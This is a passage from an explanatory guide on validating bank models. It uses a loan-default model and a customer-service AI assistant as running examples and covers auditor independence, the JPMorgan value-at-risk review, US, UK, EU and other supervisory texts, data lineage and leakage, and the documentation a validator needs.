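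The treatment reduced such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked for both groups at once reported more pollution at the treatment plants than at the control plants, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with better ones. Impartiality in Gujarat depended at least partly on how auditors were paid and supervised, whereas some psychologists have argued that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. The treatment did not make the auditors completely impartial, since 39% of the particulate readings reported in the treatment group still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeated readings.

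The treatment plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. Honest reports had an effect where someone was likely to act on them, which is what "influence" means in SR 11-7.

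The experiment cannot show which of the reform's four parts mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group received all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an unsupervised auditor could simply have kept the money. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits.

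In AI, the closest parallel is a vendor that hires a firm to evaluate its language model and then shows the report to the bank. The vendor chooses the evaluator, pays the fee and can hire a different one next time, much as the plants did. The bank should give such a report less weight than its own tests, even if the evaluator is competent. The experiment applies less well to the bank's own validators, whom the builder did not choose and who receive a salary whatever they find. A second visit can also show whether a pollution reading was right, whereas a validator has to judge whether an explanation is adequate or a reply misleading.

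The repeated readings are the easiest part to copy. Internal audit could pick one in five of the validator's tests at random and rerun them without notice. For the loan-default model, the results should match almost exactly. For the assistant, whose replies can vary between runs, internal audit would have to ask each question several times and compare the rates of wrong answers.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

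In Gujarat, the auditors had poor incentives and little supervision. JPMorgan Chase's review group was separate from the people who built and used the model, but its review still failed.

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives held by its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits. The bank measured the office's risk by value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. A one-day VaR of $100 million at 95% confidence, for example, means the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office's positions helped push the bank over its overall VaR limit. At the end of the month the bank approved a new VaR model the office had developed, and the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to a later US Senate investigation.

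The bank's internal Model Review Group had examined the new model first. A task force that the bank set up after the losses criticised the review, and Calleam reproduces its findings. The reviewers had concentrated on the methodology and on test results that the investment office itself had submitted. They did not compare the new model's results with those of the existing one, because they reasoned that the new model was more sophisticated and would therefore be more accurate. A comparison would have shown that the same positions looked about half as risky under the new model. Someone would then have had to explain the difference, although it would not have proved an error, since the old model might have overstated the risk.

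The reviewers did notice a serious weakness. Staff calculated VaR by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets (Dolfing, 2024), a process the reviewers called "error prone" and "not easily scalable". They still approved the model, with an action plan that required the office to automate the calculation. According to CFO, the bank never did. The task force also found some evidence that the reviewers had rushed because the office was pressing for approval.

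The spreadsheets did contain an error in how they measured changes in rates. The modeller meant to divide the difference between the new and old rates by their average, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended calculation gives 10/105, or 9.5%, while the spreadsheet gives 10/210, or 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, every change to which this formula applied looked half as large as it was, and the portfolio looked less volatile than it was. The task force could not establish exactly how much this lowered VaR. It also could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheets, so the reviewers may not have had a chance to see it, although they had seen the conditions that made such an error likely.

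Regulators fined the bank $1.02 billion in 2013, including $300 million from the OCC for inadequate oversight and governance and weak risk management. The lower VaR removed a warning while the traders were enlarging their positions. But the traders chose those positions and might have kept them under a correct model, so neither the fines nor the trading loss measures the effect of the failed review.

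The review group formally had managerial independence, but its data was not independent because it relied on the investment office's own tests. It also lacked the influence to make the office carry out the action plan. According to CFO, some of the office's risk managers also did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge its practices. The office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders were building the positions.

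Most of this could happen with a machine-learning model. The bank's validator could accept the data scientists' accuracy figures for the loan-default model and decide that several hundred trees must be better than the old formula. Scoring the same 10,000 applicants with both models would be quick and would not require waiting for anyone to default. If the new model predicts half as many defaults, the validator should find out why before approving it. This comparison is even more useful here than it would have been at JPMorgan, where staff could check VaR against actual profits and losses every day.

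Automated software would prevent copy-and-paste mistakes, but it would not catch a wrong divisor. The case is also a single failure, famous because it was expensive, so it doesn't show how often such reviews work. Its clearest lesson is that conditional approval needs follow-up. If the bank launches the assistant on condition that the digital team repairs the ticket tool, and nobody checks the repair, customers will be using the faulty tool with the validator's approval.

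## What supervisors ask of independent validation

If a bank ignores its validator's findings, its supervisor may eventually ask why. How far the supervisor can insist on independent validation varies by country. In the United States, the guidance changed twice in 2026. In April, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. In November, the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners, the officials who inspect banks, on what it calls "super intelligence". The term includes ordinary AI, such as the bank's customer-service assistant.

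### Which systems and banks the texts cover

SR 26-2 covers the loan-default model but not the assistant. The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because they consider it "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve adds in a footnote that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance, so the bank still has to manage the assistant's risks. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to face these risks, even without definitive guidance.

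The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that SR 26-2 also defines "model" more narrowly than SR 11-7 did. The new definition would probably still have covered JPMorgan's value-at-risk model, because the faulty spreadsheet formula was part of a complex statistical model.

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank may still need it if its models are numerous and complex, or if its business goes beyond traditional community banking. A $12 billion lender that decides every personal loan with a gradient-boosted model might need it for either reason. The OCC (2025) had already told community banks that they did not need to validate models every year, and that it would not criticise a bank solely for how often or how broadly it validated them if the bank's choice was reasonable. Total assets are a rough guide to model risk, because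 a small bank's model affects fewer applicants but each wrongly declined applicant loses as much as they would at a large bank.

The OCC's November framework, *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, 2026), fills part of the gap that SR 26-2 left. It takes its terms from a recent executive order. The OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems than to other models, which SR 26-2 already addresses. Its sixteen components range from permitted uses to cybersecurity, and those closest to a validator's work cover model risk management, testing, and internal audit and independent challenge.

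Under this framework, a bank may classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has delegated to it, and the degree of human oversight. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. SR 26-2 excludes software that only follows fixed rules, so a bank that built its inventory from that definition alone could overlook the rules-based agent.

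The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors a bank could consider, such as whether it can reverse a decision and which systems the AI has permission to use. Staff can close a ticket the assistant opened by mistake. If the digital team also let the assistant refund fees, the risk would rise even if the language model stayed the same.

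In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, chose a wider definition of a model. In *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which introduced Supervisory Statement SS1/23, the PRA explained that it meant to include machine learning with qualitative output, such as a system that recommends products to customers. The assistant's replies are also qualitative output, so SS1/23 probably covers it. But the PRA applied the statement from 17 May 2024 only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate their regulatory capital. It expects other firms to manage model risk as they would any other risk. The PRA has since updated the statement.

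Canada and Singapore did not exclude generative AI either. Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions that would cover generative AI and agents. MAS reportedly issued the final version on 7 October 2026, with start dates in 2027 and 2028.

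The EU's AI Act sorts systems by use. Assessing an individual's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so the Act's strictest requirements apply to the loan-default model. A chatbot that answers questions about fees is usually not high-risk, and the bank's main duty is to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

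| Text | Loan-default model | Customer-service assistant | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Covered, mainly at banks above $30 billion | Excluded | Guidance |
| US, Bulletin 2026-54 | Less relevant | Covered | Aid for examiners |
| UK, SS1/23 | Covered at firms within its scope | Probably covered at the same firms | Supervisory expectation |
| Canada, E-23 | Covered from May 2027 | Covered from May 2027 | Supervisory guideline |
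| Singapore, AI risk guidelines | Covered | Covered | Supervisory guidelines |
| EU, AI Act | High-risk from December 2027 | Usually only a duty to disclose that it is AI | Law |

### Separation between validator and builder

Under SR 26-2, the people who provide effective challenge need "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". The agencies also state that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, from the consultancy Management Solutions, describes this as a more flexible approach to organisational independence.

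Under SR 11-7, banks were already meant to judge independence by actions and outcomes, and developers could do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically. But the default was that validators should generally be people who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in its approval. SR 26-2 has no such default. Suppose a bank's data scientists validate one another's models and all report to the head of lending. Under SR 11-7, the bank had to explain why it had departed from the default, whereas under SR 26-2 an examiner who objects has to show that the reviews lack rigour or objectivity.

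The agencies are right that separation is not enough, as the failed review at JPMorgan showed. But rigour depends partly on structure. Gujarat's pollution auditors reported more honestly once the plants no longer chose and paid them. Structure is also easier to inspect than rigour. An examiner can learn in one meeting who sets a validator's bonus, but has to read the validator's reports, and perhaps rerun some tests, to judge the work.

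For generative and agentic AI, the OCC suggests "more independent validation" where a failure would have greater consequences. According to Morrison Foerster, banks may also adapt independence to how fast a system changes, how much its answers vary and how much it relies on an outside vendor. It is not obvious whether these factors justify more independence or less. If the vendor updates the assistant's language model every two weeks, a full independent review each time may be impractical, but frequent changes also give the digital team more chances to introduce a fault. The bank could have the digital team run a fixed set of tests after each update, while the validator chooses the tests, repeats a sample of them and does a full review after larger changes.

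The PRA is firmer about independence. The National Law Review summarises SS1/23's fourth principle as requiring "ongoing, independent and effective validation processes" that provide effective challenge to both the development and use of models. A subsidiary may rely on its parent company's validation under certain conditions. The PRA also wants a named senior manager, most likely the chief risk officer, to be accountable for the whole framework. Some firms objected during the consultation that this blurred the distinction between the first and second lines. The PRA replied that the responsibility was additional to those business and control managers already held, and allowed firms to divide it among several people.

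OSFI also expects reviewers to be independent of a model's developers. MAS reviewed selected banks in 2024 and reported that they generally used independent validators for higher-risk AI and often relied on peer review for the rest. Peer review saves money, but the reviewer and the builder would probably miss many of the same problems.

The EU relies much less on a separate validator, even though the AI Act is the only binding law among these texts. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. The provider is normally whoever develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, so the bank is the provider of its loan-default model. It must check its quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act's requirements, then declare that the model complies. No outside body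 has to examine the model, and nothing in this procedure prevents the data scientists from doing all the checking themselves. Some biometric systems and many regulated products do need an outside assessor.

EU banks will often have a separate validator anyway, because banking rules require one for the models they use to calculate capital. The AI Act also lets a bank meet most of its quality management requirements by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. An online lender that is not a bank may have no history of separate validation, even though wrongly declining an applicant does the same harm there as at a bank.

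### Validation before use

SR 26-2 accepts an urgent business need as a reason to use a model before validation is complete. SR 11-7 also recognised that validators could not always finish in time, but its examples were a lack of data or of observable prices. The lending department can claim urgency more easily than a lack of data, because a validator can check whether the data exists. The bank can protect itself by requiring the second line to agree to any early launch and by setting an expiry date for the model's approval.

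A bank following the OCC's framework may assess each use of a generative or agentic system before deployment and again after a material change. OSFI places its review stage between development and deployment. The AI Act requires the provider to complete its assessment before selling the system or putting it into service, and to repeat it after a substantial modification.

Early validation achieves little if the bank doesn't act on it. The PRA's *Overview of the principles* makes the person or committee that approves a model responsible for ensuring that the business carries out the validator's recommendations. Under that approach, whoever approved JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would have had to make sure that staff automated the spreadsheets.

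The PRA also wants firms to guard against small changes that add up. Suppose the bank recalibrates the loan-default model every month, and each recalibration raises one type of applicant's estimated default probability by 2% of its previous value, too little to look important. After twelve months the estimate has risen by about 27% (1.02¹² ≈ 1.27), so an applicant who would have scored 8% now scores slightly above 10%, and the bank declines them. The validator should compare the current model with the version they last approved, because a comparison with the previous month's version would show only the latest 2% increase.

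### What happens when a bank does not comply

SR 26-2 states that it sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that the lending department overrules the validator therefore has to show that the practice is unsafe, unsound or unlawful. SR 11-7 was not law either, but banks expected examiners to hold them to it.

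The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, also withdrew two documents that examiners used for reference: the agency's handbook on examining model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

The November framework is a reference for examiners and imposes no requirements on banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. They will probably do so anyway, because they can use it to anticipate what examiners might ask.

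More guidance may follow. In April the agencies promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it since. They have also proposed new guidance on risks from outside suppliers, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced more time for comments in November.

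State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general want Congress to go further (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). A bank that relaxes its validation because of SR 26-2 could still face hard questions from a state examiner.

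The PRA expects firms to meet SS1/23's principles, and it planned to assess a sample of firms in the first year. It met chief risk officers from 21 firms on 20 and 22 October 2025 to discuss AI and machine learning under SS1/23. The PRA's slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe model risk management as a strategic focus of its supervision. Independent validation was one of the topics, along with risk appetite, model tiering, explainability, overfitting and monitoring. *The PRA's AI roundtable*, by the consultancy Jaywing, reports that the PRA had found firms applying several core expectations inconsistently to AI models. Jaywing advises banks on these issues and has a commercial interest in the problem, but it attributes the finding to the PRA's own review.

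### Cautious second lines in the UK

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables on what holds back AI adoption, one each for UK-focused banks, global banks and insurers. The Bank of England (2026) reports that second-line risk functions remained cautious about AI, which may delay its deployment. Participants disagreed about whether this much caution was desirable or unavoidable. They attributed it to a shortage of AI expertise and a wish to show comprehensively that the firm met supervisors' expectations.

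Several participants thought traditional validation would have to change as generative and agentic systems multiplied. Validators have usually tried to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is becoming impractical for complex AI. These participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. Even so, several called SS1/23 pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

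The summary does not report how many projects were delayed or whether the delays prevented any harm. The participants were also speaking to their own supervisor, which may have made them less critical of its rules. In an April letter to ministers, Breeden and Woods (2026), both deputy governors of the Bank of England, wrote that they intended to build on the model risk principles during the year, using what they had learned from firms about good practice.

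### Proportionality or a weaker mandate

The first argument for the US change is that validators have limited time. A team with 2,000 hours a year and 40 models can spend 50 hours on each. If it identifies 30 of them as immaterial and spends only ten hours a year monitoring each one, it has 170 hours for each of the other ten. The agencies explicitly allow this lighter treatment. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) had asked the government for a similar risk-based approach and complained of "ungrounded concerns about AI use" among the agencies' staff. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have the tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even without new rules.

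The saving depends on sorting the models correctly. The lending department gains from a low rating because it means fewer tests and a faster launch, so the second line should set the rating or at least be able to overrule it. Otherwise the most important models might not get the closer scrutiny that was supposed to justify the change.

Critics can point out that the second line gets some of its influence from supervisors. A validator who tells the head of lending that an examiner will object has a strong argument, and SR 26-2 weakens that argument. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, which are part of a wider retreat from supervisory criticism. The senator's concern was cyber risk rather than validation. An opinion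 article in American Banker criticises the exclusion of AI, especially agents, which leaves bankers to resolve many of the questions themselves.

The UK roundtables offer some support for the critics. If second-line teams are careful partly because they want to satisfy supervisors, they will probably become less careful when supervisors ask for less. How much is lost depends on how much of the caution was useful, and the participants could not agree on that. A large bank with an experienced validation team and a board that listens to it may lose little. The risk is greater at a bank where validators relied on SR 11-7 to get others to listen to them.

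SR 26-2 is less than eight months old, so its effect on losses or on declined applicants will take time to appear. Banks could get earlier evidence by tracking how often business units launch models before validation is complete and how long serious findings stay open. If both figures have risen since April 2026 and the kinds of models in use have not changed, the second line has probably lost influence.

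## Data lineage and the record of how the model was built

A validator can check how a system was built only if the builder kept records. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve calls on validators to evaluate "the quality and extent of developmental evidence" and recommends starting development with a clear statement of purpose, but it does not list the records a builder should hand over.

The table sets out an evidence pack that would suit both of the bank's systems. An evaluation set is a collection of cases whose right answers are known or have been judged. A refusal occurs when a system declines to answer or act. An edge case is an input at or beyond the limits of what the builder designed the system to handle.

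| Item | Question it lets a validator answer | How to check it | What its absence implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose statement | What is the system for, and who may use it? | Compare it with how staff use the system | The validator has no agreed standard to test against |
| Data lineage | Where did each value come from, and when did the bank know it? | Trace single records and reconcile counts | Good test scores may come from bad data |
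| Design choices and rejected alternatives | Why this design and not a simpler one? | Rerun one of the rejected versions | The reported score may be the best of many attempts |
| Code and environment | Can someone else build the same system? | Rebuild it on a clean machine | The validator can test the system but not how the builder made it |
| Evaluation sets | What did the builder test? | Rescore a sample and look for overlap with the training data | Nobody can interpret the builder's scores |
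| Refusal and edge-case results | What happens with unusual or forbidden requests? | Repeat the cases and add new ones | The builder probably tested only ordinary cases |
| Known limitations | When should people not rely on it? | Try to cause each failure | The builder has not looked, since every system has some |
| Change log | Is this the version the builder tested? | Compare it with the deployed files | The test results may belong to another version |

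Validators should look at lineage early, because a fault in the data can make every later result look better than it is.

### What a lineage record contains

Data lineage is the record of where data came from and what people or software did to it before the model used it. For the loan-default model, the sources are the bank's lending system and a credit bureau. The extraction date matters because many systems keep only the current value of a field. If a borrower lost a job after taking out the loan, data extracted in 2026 may show the borrower as unemployed at the time of application.

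Filters are rules for leaving out records, such as business loans. Joins match records from different sources, usually by customer or loan number, and can lose or duplicate records. The label definition states what the model learns to predict. "Default" might mean falling 90 days behind on payments within twelve months, and changing 90 days to 60 would produce a different model. Transformations turn stored values into inputs, for example by multiplying monthly income by twelve.

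The record also needs version numbers and hashes. A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file's contents, and changing a single digit in the file will almost certainly change the string. If the validator's copy of the training data has the hash given in the pack, it is the file the builder described, though it may still contain errors.

In *PaMIR*, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 19 public credit-default datasets with enforced lineage records. For each dataset, they recorded the exact source version, the expected numbers of rows and defaults, and hashes of the raw file and the outcomes. The software stops with an error if a download does not match the record. They had found that copies of the same loan book circulate with different columns and row counts. In one dataset, some credit scores were ten times too high.

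Ordinary data checks would catch the inflated scores. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) recommends checking data for completeness, accuracy, consistency and relevance, partly with automatic rules that flag impossible values. But a training table can pass these rules and still contain information that the bank will not have when it decides on a loan, so the validator has to trace the data back to its source.

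### Tracing one loan

Suppose the validator picks a defaulted loan from the lending system. The borrower applied on 14 March 2023 with a monthly income of $3,200 and existing debts of $9,500, stopped paying in July and was 90 days behind by October. The training row correctly shows an annual income of $38,400, debts of $9,500 and a label of 1 for default. But it also contains a "hardship code" of 3, which stands for job loss. The lending system's change history shows that someone in collections entered the code on 20 November 2023, eight months after the application. The field is blank for every borrower who kept paying.

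The validator should start some traces from the lending system and others from the training table, because a sample drawn from the training table can reveal wrong values but not loans that were left out of it.

Even a few dozen traces can miss a fault that affects 1% of loans, so the validator also counts records after each step. The first count should match a figure that the builder did not produce, such as the total in the lending department's accounts. The bank's counts might look like this:

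| Step | Rows | Distinct loans | Rows marked as defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal loans at least twelve months old | 96,000 | 96,000 | 4,800 | 5.0% |
| After joining credit-bureau records | 94,800 | 93,400 | 4,480 | 4.7% |
| After removing rows without an income | 91,000 | 89,600 | 3,910 | 4.3% |

The join dropped 2,600 loans because the bureau had no record of the borrower, and it added 1,400 extra rows because the bureau had two records for some borrowers. The row count therefore fell by only 1,200, but the count of distinct loans reveals both faults. The loans lost in the two steps had a default rate of 15%, three times the average. As a result, the model was trained on borrowers who are safer than the bank's actual applicants, and its training data included no one without a bureau record or a recorded income.

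### Why a leaked field inflates the score

The hardship code is an example of data leakage, which means training or testing a model with information it will not legitimately have in real use. Leakage affects the AUC, a common score for credit models. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

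Suppose collections staff enter a code for 60% of defaulters, whatever their other characteristics, and the model would have an AUC of 0.75 without this field. With it, the model can rank those 60% above everyone who repaid, while the other 40% of defaulters are no easier to spot than before. The AUC becomes

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.90.

Testing on loans left out of training does not expose the problem, because those loans also have hardship codes. New applicants have no such codes, so the AUC falls back to 0.75 or lower after launch.

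The model's estimates for new applicants will also be too low. It has learned that a blank code is a good sign, and every new applicant has a blank code. If an applicant's true probability of default is *p*, the model estimates the default rate among similar past borrowers without a code, which is

0.4*p* / (0.4*p* + 1 − *p*).

For *p* = 16%, the result is about 7%. That is below the cutoff, so the bank makes a loan that it should decline.

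Some routine steps would preserve the leak. Sudjianto and Zhang suggest that treating missing values as a separate category can retain useful information, but here that category would be the leak. They also suggest that validators can analyse which inputs contribute most to the predictions, but the hardship code would look like one of the model's best inputs. A validator who sees an unusually powerful input should find out when the bank fills it in.

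A check for single powerful inputs can also miss columns that contain information from after the outcome. Liashkov and colleagues found 31 such columns in loan data from Bondora, a European lending platform. Their earlier rule, which removed any column with an AUC above 0.95 on its own, would have caught only one of them. The other 30 together predicted default perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, while the 46 columns available at the time of the application had an AUC of 0.768. Liashkov and colleagues now check whether the lender could have known each column's value when it scored the application.

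The validator may not be able to answer that question from the column's name. In a set of US small-business loans, the recorded loan term leaked the outcome. Loans that ran to term had lengths in whole years, so borrowers whose recorded term was a multiple of twelve months had a default rate of 3.6%, compared with 87.7% for the rest. Liashkov and colleagues test their automatic checks by recreating each leak on purpose and confirming that the check finds it. The bank's validator could do the same by adding a fake hardship code to a clean table.

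It is debatable whether some columns are leaks. *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment* (2018) removed the platform's risk grade and the interest rate as leaks, along with obvious ones such as recoveries and collection fees. Liashkov and colleagues kept Bondora's estimates of default risk because the platform had made them before lending. The right choice depends on when the model runs. If the bank sets the interest rate after seeing the model's estimate, the rate cannot be an input.

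### How common leakage is and how much it matters

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) compiled 22 reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers in all. By May 2024, the updated list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The count does not show what share of all papers have leakage, because they did not draw a representative sample. It may also be a poor guide to leakage at banks, because banks eventually learn whether their borrowers repaid.

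They sort leakage into three groups: poor separation between training and test data, inputs the model should not have, and test data that do not represent the cases of interest. The duplicate rows can cause the first, the hardship code is an example of the second, and the missing high-risk borrowers are an example of the third.

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars for which the full code and data were available. Four contained errors, the same four that had found complex machine-learning models superior to logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Once they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared or nearly did. In one paper, it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC. The bank's validator should therefore check for leakage before accepting that a model built from several hundred trees predicts default better than a simple formula.

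The effect of leakage depends on its type. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, made 600 comparisons between a leaky and a clean version of the same procedure. The largest average increase, 2.42 percentage points of AUC, came from a technique that replaces a category, such as the applicant's employer, with the average outcome for that category. If the builder calculates these averages before setting the test data aside, each test loan's outcome helps determine its own input. The increase was greatest for rare categories, falling from 5.87 points with about two cases per category to 0.61 points with fifty.

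Using the test data to choose inputs added 1.93 points, and copying some test cases into the training data added 1.52. Filling gaps with a median calculated from all the data, or using all the data to rescale the inputs, had almost no effect. Sharma did not test fields filled in after the outcome. The Bondora figures suggest that these can do far more damage, and *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) gives another example, in which models of Lending Club loans can reach accuracies above 90% when total payments are an input. A validator with little time should look first for inputs recorded after the decision, and then for test outcomes or duplicate loans in the training data.

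### Documents, prompts and logs

The assistant's data also have a lineage, even though the bank did not train the language model. Payzun and colleagues treat the documents a system searches as part of its knowledge and would validate them along with any training data.

Suppose a customer complains that the assistant quoted an overdraft fee of $25 when the bank charges $30. The log shows that the search component retrieved a passage from the 2025 fee schedule. The bank had replaced that schedule on 1 September 2026, but the software added the new one to the search index without deleting the old one. The validator can look for similar faults by comparing the index with the departments' lists of current documents. If the lists contain 412 documents and the index contains 431, at least 19 should not be there. The validator should compare names and versions as well as totals, because the totals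 can match even when the index contains an old document and lacks a current one.

Software cuts the documents into passages for the index and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and lets the search component find related text. A cut in the middle of a fee table can separate an amount from the account it applies to. The lineage therefore has to include how the software cut the documents and which embedding model it used, as well as each document's owner, version and dates of validity.

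The digital team should keep every version of the prompt and its reasons for each change. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also calls for a rationale for the settings that control how the model chooses its words. For each conversation, the log should record the prompt and model versions, the settings, the retrieved passages, the reply and any use of the ticket tool. Without these details, the validator can see that the assistant gave a wrong answer but cannot tell which component caused it.

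The system also creates new data as it runs. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's November framework suggests that banks consider data from prompts, outputs, embeddings, logs and feedback as well as the data they supply. If the digital team uses September's conversations to improve the assistant's instructions and then tests the assistant on the same conversations, the score will be too high because the team has already fixed the faults it found there.

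Logs may also contain card numbers and other personal data. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest using software that searches for typical patterns to find these, so the bank can mask them. If privacy rules require the bank to delete conversations after a few months, it could still keep the document, prompt and model versions without the customer's words.

The bank cannot trace this lineage into the vendor's training data. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of data on that scale, and the bank depends on whatever the vendor discloses. It can at least record which version of the model it used and when. Payzun and colleagues would treat a new language model, embedding model or prompt template as a controlled change and have the bank rerun accepted cases, known failures and high-risk scenarios afterward.

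### What standard documents leave out

Several standard documents can supply parts of the pack. A datasheet describes a dataset, and a model card describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that neither deals with leakage. They propose a "model info sheet" with 21 questions, in which the builder must argue that the training and test data are separate, that every input is legitimate and that the test data represent the cases of interest.

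Annex IV of the EU's AI Act requires more of the providers of high-risk systems, which will include the bank's loan-default model from December 2027. The technical documentation must explain the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. It must also include dated and signed test reports, the system's limitations and the changes made to the system during its life. The Annex does not require record counts after each step or the data itself. Providers write the documentation mainly for the authorities, so a customer who buys a high-risk system may never see it.

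Since January 2025, certified health-record software in the United States has had to offer users 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools such as sepsis alerts. These cover who built and paid for the tool, its training data, validation, performance, known risks and monitoring plans. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC, the federal office responsible, first proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removed only 14 but still dropped the source attributes.

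ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened this information during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. Most public commenters opposed the change. Some replied that the main readers had always been the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, whose work resembles a validator's, rather than clinicians. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their contracts and with every update. A bank can do the same with a vendor if it has enough bargaining power.

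### Paperwork and the reproduction test

An argument like ONC's applies to banks, where builders may fill in templates that nobody reads. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that false claims in an info sheet could reassure reviewers, and that nobody can verify the sheet without the code, data and computing environment. Reading the four civil-war papers would not have revealed any of their errors.

A bank can test whether a model's documentation pack is usable by asking a competent outsider, such as an analyst from another department, to reproduce the result from it without the builder's help. Most research would fail this test. Vadaliya's *Nine ways a paper tells you it won't reproduce* cites an audit of 400 papers from two leading AI conferences, which found that none documented everything a reader would need to rebuild the work.

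For the loan-default model, the analyst rebuilds the training table from the original extracts and compares its counts and hashes with those in the pack. They then retrain the model and score the same 10,000 applicants. The hardware or the order of calculations can cause small differences, so the bank should decide beforehand how many changed lending decisions it will accept. Any question the analyst has to ask the builder indicates that the pack is missing information.

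The assistant is harder to reproduce because its replies vary and the vendor may have withdrawn the old model. The analyst can still rebuild the index and check that the same questions retrieve the same passages. If the model is still available, the analyst can also compare the rates of wrong answers over repeated runs. The digital team should keep the original replies in case the vendor withdraws the model.

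A week spent reproducing the loan-default model would use about a quarter of the 170 hours that the validation team in the earlier example had for each important model. For a less important model, the analyst could rebuild only the training table or repeat a single join.

The test's one serious weakness is that an analyst who follows the pack exactly will include the hardship code and get the same inflated AUC of 0.90. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct. The bank should have the analyst trace a few loans back to the lending system and check when each input became available, even if every number in the pack matches.

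## Evaluation sets, refusals and edge cases

A builder can have clean data and a reproducible score and still have tested the wrong cases. If the digital team has spent three months improving the assistant on the same 500 questions, a high score on them mostly means the team has fixed the faults it knew about. The validator needs an evaluation set the builder has not seen, and needs to know the right response to each case. Sometimes the right response is to refuse the request or pass the customer to a person.

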